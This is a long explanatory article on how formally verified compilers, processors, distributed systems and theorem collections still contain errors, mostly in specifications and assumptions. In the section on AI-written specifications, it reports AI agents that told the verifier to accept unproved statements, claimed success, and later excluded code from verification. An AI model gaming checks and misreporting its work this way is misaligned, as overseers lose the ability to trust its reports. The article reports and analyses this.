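- On several processors, the model omitted some of the registers that a pseudo-instruction overwrites. No wrong code resulted, because CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers. But if a developer had added a common optimisation, in which functions that call no others skip saving their return address, CompCert would have generated wrong code on some of these processors "though all proofs would go through". This was a specification error waiting for someone to rely on it.
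- The Kalray processor has a "speculative load", which returns 0 when a program reads from an invalid address instead of stopping the program. CompCert-KVX's model gave 0 for every address outside the blocks of memory that the program had allocated. The processor hands out memory in larger pages, so an address just past the end of a block may be perfectly valid to it, and the load returns whatever is stored there. This was again a specification error. The developers corrected the model to say that the result could be anything.

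Printing caused simpler mistakes. Some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third were printed with their arguments in the wrong order, and CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and". Both mistakes had gone unnoticed because programs rarely need these instructions. Random testing caught the "nand" mistake.

None of the problems in the audit lay in the proved parts of CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé say bugs were concentrated in the last stage because printing code is tedious to write, the expansions have many cases that nobody had tested systematically, and developers have to keep the model and the expansion code consistent across separate files. They remark that academics put much effort into removing the axioms and the extractor from the trusted computing base, although neither had produced a known bug. They would instead prioritize testing the assembly model against real processors.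 However, their count depends on where people had looked, and wrong output from a printer is much easier to notice than a subtle flaw in an extractor.

An older bug, which the audit does not discuss, did involve proved code. CompCert's proof at first covered only programs compiled as a single unit, while most real C programs consist of many files joined by a linker. When researchers tried to extend the proof to separate files, they found that version 2.4 could miscompile a program split in two. One file declared a constant pointer, and the other initialised it to the address of a variable x. While compiling the first file, CompCert treated the pointer as having no value, inferred that writing through the pointer could not change x, and replaced x + x with 2. The correct answer was 0. The optimisation's proof was valid, but it depended on the compiler having access to the whole program. This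 was an assumption error, and the developers removed the assumption in version 2.7, in 2016, by extending the theorem to separate compilation.

### CompCert's record since then

CompCert's *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) corrected two more errors in its processor models. One concerned how PowerPC processors treat register 0 in certain memory addresses, and the other concerned how x86 processors set a flag after comparing floating-point numbers. In both cases the generated code was right, but it "was proved correct against the wrong specification". The errors did not harm users, but the proof had given them no assurance that the code would be right for these instructions.

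The most recent fixes are minor. CompCert 3.16, from September 2025, began to reject variable names consisting of a single dollar sign, which confuse some assemblers. Version 3.17, from February 2026, corrected how the unproved front end converts values in C's "switch" statements and does some compile-time arithmetic. It also stopped the compiler from emitting memory accesses in a form that 64-bit ARM processors do not support, a mistake much like the oversized PowerPC offset of 2011. According to CompCert's news page, the compiler passed qualification in March 2026 for a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time that anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software based on the compiler used.

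CakeML, another verified compiler, closes some of the gaps where CompCert's bugs have appeared. It compiles a dialect of ML, and its developers have proved its parser and type inference correct. They also ran the compiler on itself inside the proof assistant HOL, which gave them a proved binary of the compiler. CakeML produces machine code directly, so it has no printing stage like CompCert's. It still depends on processor models, and Monniaux and Boulmé mention that it once had trouble with oversized numbers in instructions for MIPS-64 processors. There seem to be no public reports from 2025 or 2026 of CakeML miscompiling a program, but this is limited reassurance because nobody has spent six CPU-years looking for such errors.

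### A published proof with a gap

CompCert's model of C does not include threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory. Threads are hard for compilers because a processor may reorder memory operations, so one core's writes can reach another core in an unexpected order. Since 2011, C and C++ have had atomic operations, which come with guarantees about order. A compiler keeps these guarantees by adding fences, instructions that delay later memory operations until earlier ones have taken effect. A mapping lists the instructions to use for each atomic operation.

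In 2012 Mark Batty and colleagues published a proof that two mappings to IBM's POWER processors were correct, and by analogy the result extended to ARMv7. Both mappings put a heavy fence next to every operation of the strongest kind, called sequentially consistent. The "leading-sync" mapping puts it before the operation and the "trailing-sync" mapping after it. Manerkar, Trippel and colleagues (2016), in *Counterexamples and Proof Loophole for the C/C++ to POWER and ARMv7 Trailing-Sync*, showed that the trailing version is wrong. One of their two counterexamples has four threads and two variables, x and y, which both start at 0:

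1. The first thread sets x to 1.
2. The second thread sets y to 1.
3. The third thread reads x and gets 1, then reads y and gets 0.
4. The fourth thread reads y and gets 1, then reads x and gets 0.

The first read in each of the last two threads is of a weaker kind, called an acquire. All the other operations are sequentially consistent, and the standard requires that these fit into a single order. Call the two writes Wx and Wy, and the two final reads Ry and Rx. The third thread had already seen the new x when it read y, so Wx comes before Ry. It got the old value of y, so Ry comes before Wy. The same reasoning about the fourth thread puts Wy before Rx and Rx before Wx. Together:

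Wx < Ry < Wy < Rx < Wx

No order can put Wx before itself, so the standard forbids this outcome. With the trailing-sync mapping, however, neither the third thread nor the fourth has a heavy fence between its two reads. POWER processors therefore allow the outcome, and researchers have observed it on real hardware.

The proof failed because Batty and colleagues built the single order from only the direct relations between sequentially consistent operations. They stated that any order respecting those relations would meet the standard's other requirements, but their construction left out connections that run through a weaker operation. Here, Wx has to come before Ry only because of the acquire read between them. Batty and colleagues confirmed the mistake when Manerkar and colleagues wrote to them. Of the four kinds of error, this is closest to a proof-checker error, with human readers as the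 checker.

*TriCheck* (2016) made the discovery while evaluating the memory rules of RISC-V, a newer processor design. It compiled its tests using the trailing-sync mapping, which had supposedly been proven correct. Its tool runs through small programs with every combination of ordering guarantees and compares the outcomes that C allows with those that a model of the processor allows. The tool reported two mismatches on a processor model similar to ARMv7.

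Neither GCC nor Clang used the exact mapping, so these counterexamples did not affect programs compiled with them. Around the same time, however, other researchers found a counterexample to the leading-sync mapping too, which left C without any mapping to POWER or ARMv7 that could be proved correct. They proposed fixing this by weakening the standard's ordering rules.

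## What has gone wrong in formally verified hardware?

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert both rely on a model of the processor. It is up to chip designers to ensure that a real chip behaves like the model, and one expensive mistake in the 1990s made them take formal verification seriously.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 divided numbers by a method called SRT, which produces two bits of the answer at each step where the previous chip had produced one. Each step starts with a partial remainder p and the divisor d, chooses a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and computes the next partial remainder:

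p′ = 4(p − q·d)

The method works as long as p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3, so q must always lie within 2/3 of p/d. To choose q quickly, the Pentium looked it up in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of p and d. Many entries held 0 because they stood for combinations that can never occur. Five other entries also held 0 but should have held 2, because their combinations can occur, though rarely. In those cases p/d is close to 8/3. Choosing 0 then makes the next ratio nearly 32/3, four times the limit, and later steps cannot correct the error.

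In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel's testers had found the fault in May, but the company thought it trivial because it affected only one in 9 billion values. After weeks of bad publicity Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

Intel blamed a faulty script for the five missing entries in the Pentium's division table. For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff read the table off the silicon under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He traced them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. If he is right, a proof that the circuit matched that definition would have succeeded despite the bug. Catching the bug by proof would have required trying to prove that the chip divides correctly.

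### What Intel proved about the Core i7

Since then, arithmetic circuits have been a focus of formal verification at Intel, according to two of its engineers (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021). Testing every input is impossible, because a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Intel mainly uses symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulation puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and works out the values on the other wires. A symbolic simulation puts a variable on each input wire and works out a formula for every other wire, so one run covers all inputs.

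In 2009, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, described the most ambitious of these projects up to then. The execution cluster is the part of the processor that does the calculations for every microinstruction, the small operations into which the chip breaks a program's instructions. The Core i7 has more than 2,700 of them. The engineers dropped the usual large-scale testing of this cluster and spent about 20 person-years on proofs instead. For each microinstruction they proved a statement of this form:

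if the basic, internal and environment constraints hold, then result = spec(microinstruction, source data)

The engineers proved the internal constraints separately, using an invariant with roughly 800 parts. The environment constraints describe what the rest of the chip sends to the cluster. The engineers turned each of these assumptions into an automatic check and ran the checks during simulations of the whole chip, which the software projects had no easy way to do. Many of the assumptions needed correction.

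Even so, five bugs got past the verification. Three reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than for any other cluster, and tests of the full chip design caught the other two before manufacture. In two of the five cases the engineers had not finished the relevant proof in time. The other three were specification errors:

- The specification of one store operation treated a certain signal as irrelevant, so the proof allowed the cluster to raise it wrongly when the data was negative infinity.
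- The cluster followed its protocol for talking to the memory system correctly, but the protocol itself led to the wrong kind of fault for some memory accesses.
- Both the circuit and its specification had inherited material from an earlier project, and both lacked a change that the designers had meant to make to a floating-point flag.

The third case is the hardware version of a weakness in seL4's refinement proofs, which cannot reveal a mistake that both levels share. Kaivola and colleagues thought an automatic comparison with the separate model used for testing would probably have caught at least two of the three. They said the largest systematic difficulty in writing the specifications was deciding what to leave open. Intel's manuals might leave a result undefined even though old programs relied on what earlier chips had done. In that case, a specification taken straight from the manual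 would have been too weak.

### Properties that pass because nothing happens

Arithmetic at least comes with an agreed idea of the right answer. For the circuits that decide which part of a chip may use a shared connection, engineers have to write many small properties themselves. They usually check these with a model checker, a program that explores every state the design can reach and looks for one that breaks the property. A typical property is that every request is eventually followed by a grant:

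G(request → F grant)

G means "at all times" and F means "now or at some later time". The circuit under test receives its inputs from the rest of the chip, so the engineers also write a model of that environment. If a mistake in this model keeps the request wire at 0, the property passes no matter how the circuit would handle a request.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa proposed an efficient way to detect such vacuous passes in 1997. The engineer replaces part of the formula and runs the model checker again. Putting "false" in place of "F grant" gives

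G(request → false)

which is true only if no request ever occurs. If this formula passes as well, the original pass was vacuous. One replacement is enough, because "false" is the hardest condition to satisfy: a formula that passes with "false" in that position would pass with anything there. If the new formula fails, the model checker produces a run in which a request does occur. The engineer can then look at that run and see the original property doing some work.

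Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the environment model. The figure is often quoted without its context, which is one laboratory's experience with first runs, before engineers had corrected anything. It does not mean that a fifth of the properties proved about finished chips are vacuous.

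Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which engineers did not always regard a vacuous pass as a problem. Suppose a circuit gives each user a turn in a fixed rotation, whether or not anyone has asked. The property "every request is eventually granted" still passes when "true" replaces "request", so the pass is vacuous by the replacement test. But an engineer may be happy with the design, so someone has to judge what each vacuous pass means.

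Nor does the check find properties that nobody wrote. A circuit that grants the connection to two users at once can satisfy the request property without any vacuity. (Mutation testing reverses the procedure by altering the design and keeping the property.)

### Testing and proving things about Arm's specification

Anyone who verifies a compiler, a kernel or a processor needs a description of what each instruction in the processor's instruction set does. Arm, whose processor designs went into 21.3 billion chips in 2017, used to publish this description in manuals written for people to read. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to turn the manuals into a specification that a computer could run. The manuals for the two processor families had more than 6,000 pages and 50,000 lines of "pseudocode", which looks like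 a program but had never had to run. Correcting its syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines, though few of these errors would have confused a human reader.

Once the specification could run, Reid could test it with the programs that Arm uses to test processors, including over 11,000 for the 64-bit instruction set. One test failed where the English text and the pseudocode disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English, and someone had resolved the conflict by changing the test to match the simulator. Arm's architects, who design the instruction set, said that the pseudocode had been right. Arm then corrected the English, the test and the simulator.

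For v8-M, the version for small devices such as sensors and appliances, Reid also traced how secret data could flow through the specification. This revealed some errors where the text did not express what the architects intended, and others where the intent itself was flawed because they had not thought of certain attacks. Comparing the specification with processors or simulators could not have revealed the flaws in intent if everyone had built what the architects asked for.

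Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, also used the specification to check processors. A model checker went through every sequence of instructions up to a certain length and compared the effect of the last instruction with the specification. It found defects in all eight processors tested. In one, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place, but only after a particular arrangement of instructions. The shortest sequence that triggered this fault had five instructions, and the model checker found the fault in two minutes. The defects were all in the implementations, and the comparison revealed no error in the published part of the specification. Because the checks had a length limit, a pass did not prove that a processor would handle longer sequences correctly.

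The specification still contained further errors, however. In his blog post *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, Reid explains that a runnable specification describes what a processor does but is bad at capturing what must never happen. An architect who adds a feature may therefore break a basic guarantee without anyone noticing. For *Who guards the guards?* (2017), he wrote a second, much shorter specification of v8-M and used an automatic solver to check the first against it. The shorter specification consists of 38 invariants and 23 other properties, drawn from rules in the manual, recent bugs and conversations with the architects.

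One rule concerns "lockup", a state in which the processor stops because it has met a fault that it cannot report. In simplified form, the formal version is:

if the processor leaves lockup in this step, then the step includes a cold reset, a warm reset, entry to debugging or the start of an exception

The solver searches for any step that the 15,000-line specification allows and the rule forbids. Reid's thesis, *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (2019), reports 12 bugs in the formal text and nine issues in the English, despite thorough earlier testing. Many were ordinary programming mistakes, such as an unset variable or a safety check placed after the action it was meant to guard. In one case, the specification passed a value for which "true" meant secure to a function for which "true" meant not secure. The most serious bug affected processors without the security features.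 All their memory accesses should count as non-secure, but the specification treated some as secure.

Sometimes a check failed because of the English rule rather than the formal text. Under one rule, entering lockup leaves the record of pending and active exceptions unchanged. This was true of the previous version of the architecture, but nobody had updated the rule. Another rule gave a value for the program counter, the register that holds the processor's place in the program, and the solver kept finding a value four higher. The value in the rule turned out to be the one a debugger displays.

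None of the 12 bugs had affected Arm's processors, because the designers also had the English text and the test suites. A proof of a kernel or compiler based on the formal text alone would have inherited the bugs. Reid's proofs were also incomplete, since the solver proved 299 of 315 conditions, refuted three and ran out of time on 13. Seven of those 13 concerned invariants that the other proofs assume, so Reid regarded the tool as a way to find bugs and did not claim that it guaranteed all the properties.

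Errors of this kind reach working software. Reid's thesis mentions a security hole in Xen, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. Intel's and AMD's specifications of the SYSRET instruction were inconsistent, which let attackers gain extra privileges on Intel processors. CompCert also needed a correction because a processor manual described an instruction incompletely. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) found bugs in the reference manual for Intel-style 64-bit processors when they wrote a formal description of 3,155 instruction variants and tested it on more than 7,000 cases.

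### Correct processors that leak secrets

In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that work even on processors whose instructions all give the right results. Both exploit the way fast processors run instructions before confirming that they should run. At a branch, for example, the processor predicts which way the program will go and runs the instructions on that path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results.

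In the simplest form of Spectre, the victim code checks whether a number x is within the bounds of a list A, reads A[x], and uses the result as a position in a second list B.

1. The attacker calls the code many times with acceptable values of x, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies an x that is out of bounds and leads to a secret byte s. While the check is still in progress, the processor reads s and then reads B at a position that depends on s.
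3. The check fails. The processor discards both results, and the registers and memory contain what they would have contained if the two reads had never happened.
4. The part of B that the processor read is still in the cache. The attacker times reads from different parts of B, and the fast one reveals s.

Meltdown works regardless of what code the victim runs. A program tries to read kernel memory it isn't allowed to access, and the processor correctly raises a fault. On the affected chips, later instructions could use the value before the fault takes effect, leaving traces that stay in the cache.

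An instruction-set specification describes registers and memory but not how long anything takes. Designers rely on this freedom when they optimise processors. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2016 that all the optimisations in a modern processor should be invisible to the programmer, with the same overall effect as running the instructions one at a time. Their method compares exactly the parts of the processor's state that the instruction set defines, so a chip vulnerable to Spectre could pass every check.

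For the chip, this omission is a specification error. The secret could leak even if every assumption behind an instruction-set proof were true, because the proven property was too weak to guarantee the secrecy people expected. For a program whose confidentiality proof relies on the hardware to hide timing, the same omission is an assumption error.

A formal model from Arm shows how small the omission looks on paper. Marinas (2020), in *A Formal Model of Cache Speculation Side Channels*, defines confidentiality by comparing two runs, as the seL4 proof does, and gives two versions of what the attacker can see. In the first version, the attacker's view is

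the value at each memory address the attacker may read

and in the second it is

the value at each such address, and whether that address is in the cache

Nothing else in the property has to change. Under the first definition the two Spectre runs look identical, and under the second they differ.

By 2021, comprehensive formal verification of execution clusters had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*. After Spectre and Meltdown, Bar Kama and Kaivola used the existing tools to look for leaks instead of wrong results, and they found previously unknown potential leaks.

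### Contracts between hardware and software

Programmers cannot deal with this alone, since they rarely know how a processor works inside, and the next model may work differently. Researchers have therefore proposed adding a second document to the instruction set. A hardware-software leakage contract attaches an observation to each step of a program, which describes what that step may reveal. Write C(P, σ) for the list of observations when program P starts in state σ, and H(P, σ) for everything an attacker can measure on the real processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program P and all states σ and σ′,

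if C(P, σ) = C(P, σ′), then H(P, σ) = H(P, σ′)

where both runs start with the same cache contents and other hidden state. The attacker can then learn nothing beyond what the contract lists. This splits the work in two. The chip maker shows that the processor satisfies the contract, and the programmer shows that C does not depend on the secret. It follows that H does not depend on it either, and the programmer never has to look inside the chip.

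*Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) uses two contracts, both of which describe the program as if the processor ran it in order and without speculation. Under seq-ct, a step may reveal which instruction runs and which memory addresses it uses. Seq-arch is a weaker guarantee because a step may also reveal the values that the program loads from memory. An encryption program has to load its key, so seq-arch gives the key no protection. Under seq-ct, the key is safe as long as it never influences a branch or an address, which cryptographic programmers already try to ensure.

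The Spectre example violates both contracts. When two states differ only in the secret byte s, sequential execution produces the same observations for both under either contract, because the bounds check fails and the program never reads s. The attacker's measurements of the two states still differ.

A contract can still omit what an attacker measures, because H is itself a model. If H covers only cache timing and the attacker measures the chip's power consumption, the secret can leak even though the theorem is true. But a contract makes chip makers write down a promise that had previously gone unstated, and people can test it. The 2025 work tests contracts by running generated programs on open-source processor designs before manufacture.

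It is harder to prove that a processor satisfies a leakage contract. *Granite* (2026) proposes a method that lets engineers verify a processor in parts. However, *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026), a tutorial from October, concludes that current verification techniques "do not scale to complex commercial processors", and that designers have no established method for building a chip with a contract in mind. Developers whose software depends on such a contract, or on the related hardware support that seL4's time protection needs, must for now trust chip makers without proof.

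## How often was the specification at fault?

The errors in seL4, CompCert and Intel's processors were found through unconnected bug reports, tests and audits, so they give no clear idea of what share of errors lies in specifications. The closest thing to a proper count comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, for which Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems. In these systems, several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails.

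### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, use well-known protocols (Paxos and Raft) to make all the servers process requests in the same order. The third, Chapar, is a simple database with the weaker guarantee that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. In all three, the proved code relies on a thin layer of unproved code, called the shim layer, to send messages and write to disk.

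Of the 16 bugs Fonseca and colleagues found, two were in specifications, three in the verification tools and 11 in or around the shim layer. They found no protocol bugs, although they had looked specifically for them. They found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, but they warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger products with far more users.

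One bug was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to recognise duplicate requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so if the original did arrive, a server that misses the duplicate may add 2 to a counter when asked to add 1. IronFleet's server did recognise duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch this feature off, the server still passed verification. They also proved, from the specification alone, that a single request could take a counter to any value.

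IronFleet's developers agreed that the gap existed but not that it was a bug. They said they had known about it, and that their definition of the property they had proved did not include handling each request exactly once. They said an application could remove duplicates itself, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, since programmers generally expect such a library to handle duplicates. Because a specification error is a mismatch with what people intended, whether this was one depends on whose intentions count.

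The other specification bug was a simple mistake in an example program for Chapar. In the example, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and the program should check that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. Instead it checked that the post was not empty, which could not fail because the program had just established that the post read "Uploaded".

The tool bugs show how a verification can appear to succeed when no proof exists. IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, ran the verifier on each file and searched the output for the number of errors. If the prover crashed, the crash message appeared further down, but NuBuild had already stopped reading, so it reported success even for programs that asserted something false. The researchers noticed the bug because the prover was crashing on them, as IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

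Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about networks, disks and memory. Verdi saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another bug was in code that Coq had generated from a proved function. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof was sound, but it relied on the false assumption, built into Coq's mathematics, that a function never runs out of memory.

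By the narrow count, then, specifications were at fault in 2 of 16 cases, or 12.5%. If IronFleet's developers are right, the figure is 1 of 15. But the proofs also depend on how the shim layer behaves, and Fonseca and colleagues describe this expectation as a low-level specification. On a definition of "specification" that includes the assumptions, the 11 shim-layer bugs count as well:

(2 + 11) / 16 = 13/16 ≈ 81%

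The three tool bugs stay outside on either definition.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, but neither specification bug made a server misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can misbehave only if its code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but there was no mistake in the code for it to hide.

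### Checking the specifications themselves

A study of Amazon's software found almost the opposite proportions. The C library aws-c-common provides basic data structures to other Amazon software, including its encryption tools. Amazon's engineers wrote 169 small proofs for it, each covering one function, and a model checker re-runs them whenever someone changes the code. The specifications are also written in C. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year moving all 169 proofs to a different verification tool and checking whether the specifications made sense (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021).

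They list seven errors, six of them in specifications or in the code that supports them. One concerned a buffer, a block of memory with a capacity (the space reserved) and a length (the space in use). The specification required a valid buffer to have memory only for its length, when it should have required memory for the whole capacity, so a buffer with a capacity of 100, a length of 0 and no memory counted as valid. The mistake had been there for at least two years.

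Another mistake was in the proof for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and reports an error if the result is too large. When the function reported an error, the specification should have checked that *a* × *b* was too large, but it checked *a* + *b*. The proof still passed because the engineers had allowed only two values of *a*, 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, to save time. When *a* is 0, the product is never too large. When *a* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, every *b* that makes the product too large also makes the sum too large. The mistake appears only with other values of *a*. For example, if *a* = 3 and *b* = 2⁶³, the product is too large but the sum is not.

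Amazon corrected the formula by using the model checker's own overflow test. However, when engineers build the library for that model checker, the same test also replaces the multiplication function. Priya and colleagues note that the corrected proof compares the test with itself and covers none of the code that customers run.

A third proof had "and" instead of "or" in a condition, so the condition could never hold and the assertion it guarded never ran. This error also went unnoticed for at least two years, even though the model checker's coverage report showed that the line was never reached.

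The sixth error on the list could also be classed as an assumption error. To save time, one proof replaced a function that deletes an entry from a table with a simplified stand-in, which did not reduce the count of entries. Priya and colleagues call this a specification bug, but it is also a false belief about how another piece of code behaves. The seventh error was in the library itself. A function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeroes broke one of C's rules and could give the wrong answer. Amazon's model checker had never checked the function because a substitute replaced it during verification.

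Five or six of the seven errors at Amazon were in specifications, compared with two of 16 in the distributed systems. Much of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. Fonseca and colleagues subjected running servers to lost packets and failing disks, while Priya and colleagues re-examined proofs of a library that Amazon had already verified and tested heavily. The buffer bug also prompted a review of all Amazon's proofs of this kind, which revealed many more problems, so the total there was higher than six.

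### When the code and the specification are both wrong

Notional Finance's smart contract, whose vacuous specification Goldweber and colleagues cite, is a case where the two mistakes did match. Notional lends cryptocurrency against collateral. Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report* describes how an attacker could have borrowed more than the collateral was worth:

1. The attacker switches on a special type of account for one currency, say ETH.
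2. They deposit a second currency, DAI, as collateral. The contract now correctly checks both.
3. They switch the account's special currency from ETH to DAI. Because of a logic error, the contract counts the DAI twice.
4. They borrow against twice the collateral they have and leave with the money.

Three firms had audited this code and missed the error. Notional had also commissioned a formal check "explicitly designed to detect this particular vulnerability". Unlike the early-warning designers, who forgot the moon, somebody here had foreseen the exact problem and written a rule against it, but the rule did not work. Notional attributes this to human error and does not discuss the rule's logic.

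An outside hacker reported the flaw, and Notional disabled the code within an hour. Nobody lost money because of the flaw, and Notional paid the hacker a $1 million reward.

### When AI writes the specification

People wrote the specifications in all these projects. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes a project in which AI agents, using first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, specifications and proofs for a large collection of security software, except for one small component, a hash map, which was human work. The software was written in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results. The verifier divided the proof work into 49,280 separate statements and proved them all.

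The collection still contained real bugs. One was in the agent's version of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes and is meant to withstand quantum computers. One step of the scheme packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits in each number, which is right only for the smallest size. All the proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest size. Only the official tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

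Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, though more exactly the specification was too weak. For FrodoKEM, the agents had proved only that the program never fails while running, for instance by reading outside an array. No formula stated what the packing step should compute, so a version that filled the list with zeroes could have passed too. The agents proved no more than this for any post-quantum scheme or network protocol in the collection. They proved that the code computes the right result for only some simpler components, such as the AES cipher. The total of 49,280 proved statements can easily mislead readers about how much of the code was proved to compute the right result.

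A mistake in the SSH software, which encrypts remote logins, was harder to spot. Both ends of an SSH connection derive their keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The standard requires

hash(K, H, X, session identifier)

and the agent's program computed

hash(K, X, H, session identifier)

The opening handshake worked because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, failed. If Philipp had tested the program only against a copy of itself, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked. An agent that writes the code, the specification and the tests can make the same mistake in all three.

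The agents also made a type of error that is rare among human engineers. When an agent could not prove some statements about another encryption scheme, it instructed the verifier to accept them without proof and then reported success. The supervisor noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. An agent then excluded many parts of the code from verification instead. This is sometimes legitimate, so Philipp could not ban it outright, and catching misuse still depends on human review.

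Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed six weeks to produce a comparable version of FrodoKEM, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision. This is only one comparison, but if other proofs come to require nearly as little human time, reviewing specifications will take up most of the human effort.

The AI-written Lean version of zlib, known as lean-zip, came out better. In April 2026 a researcher gave the code to a Claude agent and asked it to look for security holes, having removed the theorems so that the agent would not assume there was nothing to find. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the agent ran the library on almost 106 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two bugs elsewhere:

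- The part that opens ZIP archives believed whatever size a file's header claimed. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve the memory. This part of the library had no theorems at all.
- Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on, reserved *n* + 24 bytes for an array of *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reserved 23 bytes and was ready to write far more into them.

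The runtime bug is an assumption error. The archive bug is harder to classify. kirancodes.me calls it a missing specification, but it is simpler to call it a bug in unproved code, because the main theorem covers only compression and decompression and remains true whatever the archive code does. The search found no specification errors, but it was not designed to find them. It used random inputs and memory checkers, which reveal crashes but would not reveal that a theorem was weaker than its users supposed.

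### Misstated theorems

Mathematics allows something closer to a real error rate, because researchers can go through a whole collection of formal theorems and compare each with a published text. The formal statement of the theorem is the specification. It is easy to get wrong in small ways. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine to most readers:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

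Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Published error rates for such collections vary widely:

- *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems for testing AI provers. Most of the problems were simpler in their formal version than in the original.
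- Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal, and experts reviewed every one. AI models then checked the results and found mistakes in 11 of the 50, or 22%.
- FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, mostly of open problems, had received 511 corrections by October 2026. That is about 14 for every 100 statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.

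The Annals figure is the most informative, because the mistakes had survived careful work and expert review. The AI audit also found seven papers whose printed theorem was false because of a missing assumption, usually a trivial one. In one, an inequality has log ℓ on its larger side. When ℓ = 1, log ℓ is 0, so the inequality would require a positive number to be at most 0. Browning and colleagues fixed all the problems before releasing the collection, and nobody has reported another since.

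*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a much larger audit, which ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five collections and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong. These counts don't give a usable rate, because many of the collections are copies of one another and some of the warnings are false alarms. One problem in an earlier version of a collection concerned the smallest number of steps after which a sequence repeats. Its formal version required that the sequence not repeat after any smaller number of steps. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence met the condition, and any conclusion would have followed.

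These rates mostly describe statements that nobody had yet proved, and proving a statement rules out some errors. Nobody can prove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, because it is false. Xena applies this reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with an enormous proof that the company Axiom's AI has now formalised. The formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but much weaker evidence that it isn't accidentally too easy to prove, which was the usual mistake in miniF2F.

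Proof checkers have also occasionally been at fault. A post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of one case. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its proof checker. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of an obviously false statement, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

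### All the cases together

The table sorts the errors by kind and counts each one once. The assumption column uses the same test applied to the Warsaw landing and also includes bugs in unproved code. A dash means the search did not cover that kind of error.

| Case | Specification | Assumption or unproved code | Proved code breaks its specification | Proof checker or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
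| seL4, verified configurations, release 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CompCert and its Kalray fork, 2011–2022 | at least 6 | at least 11 | 0 | 0 |
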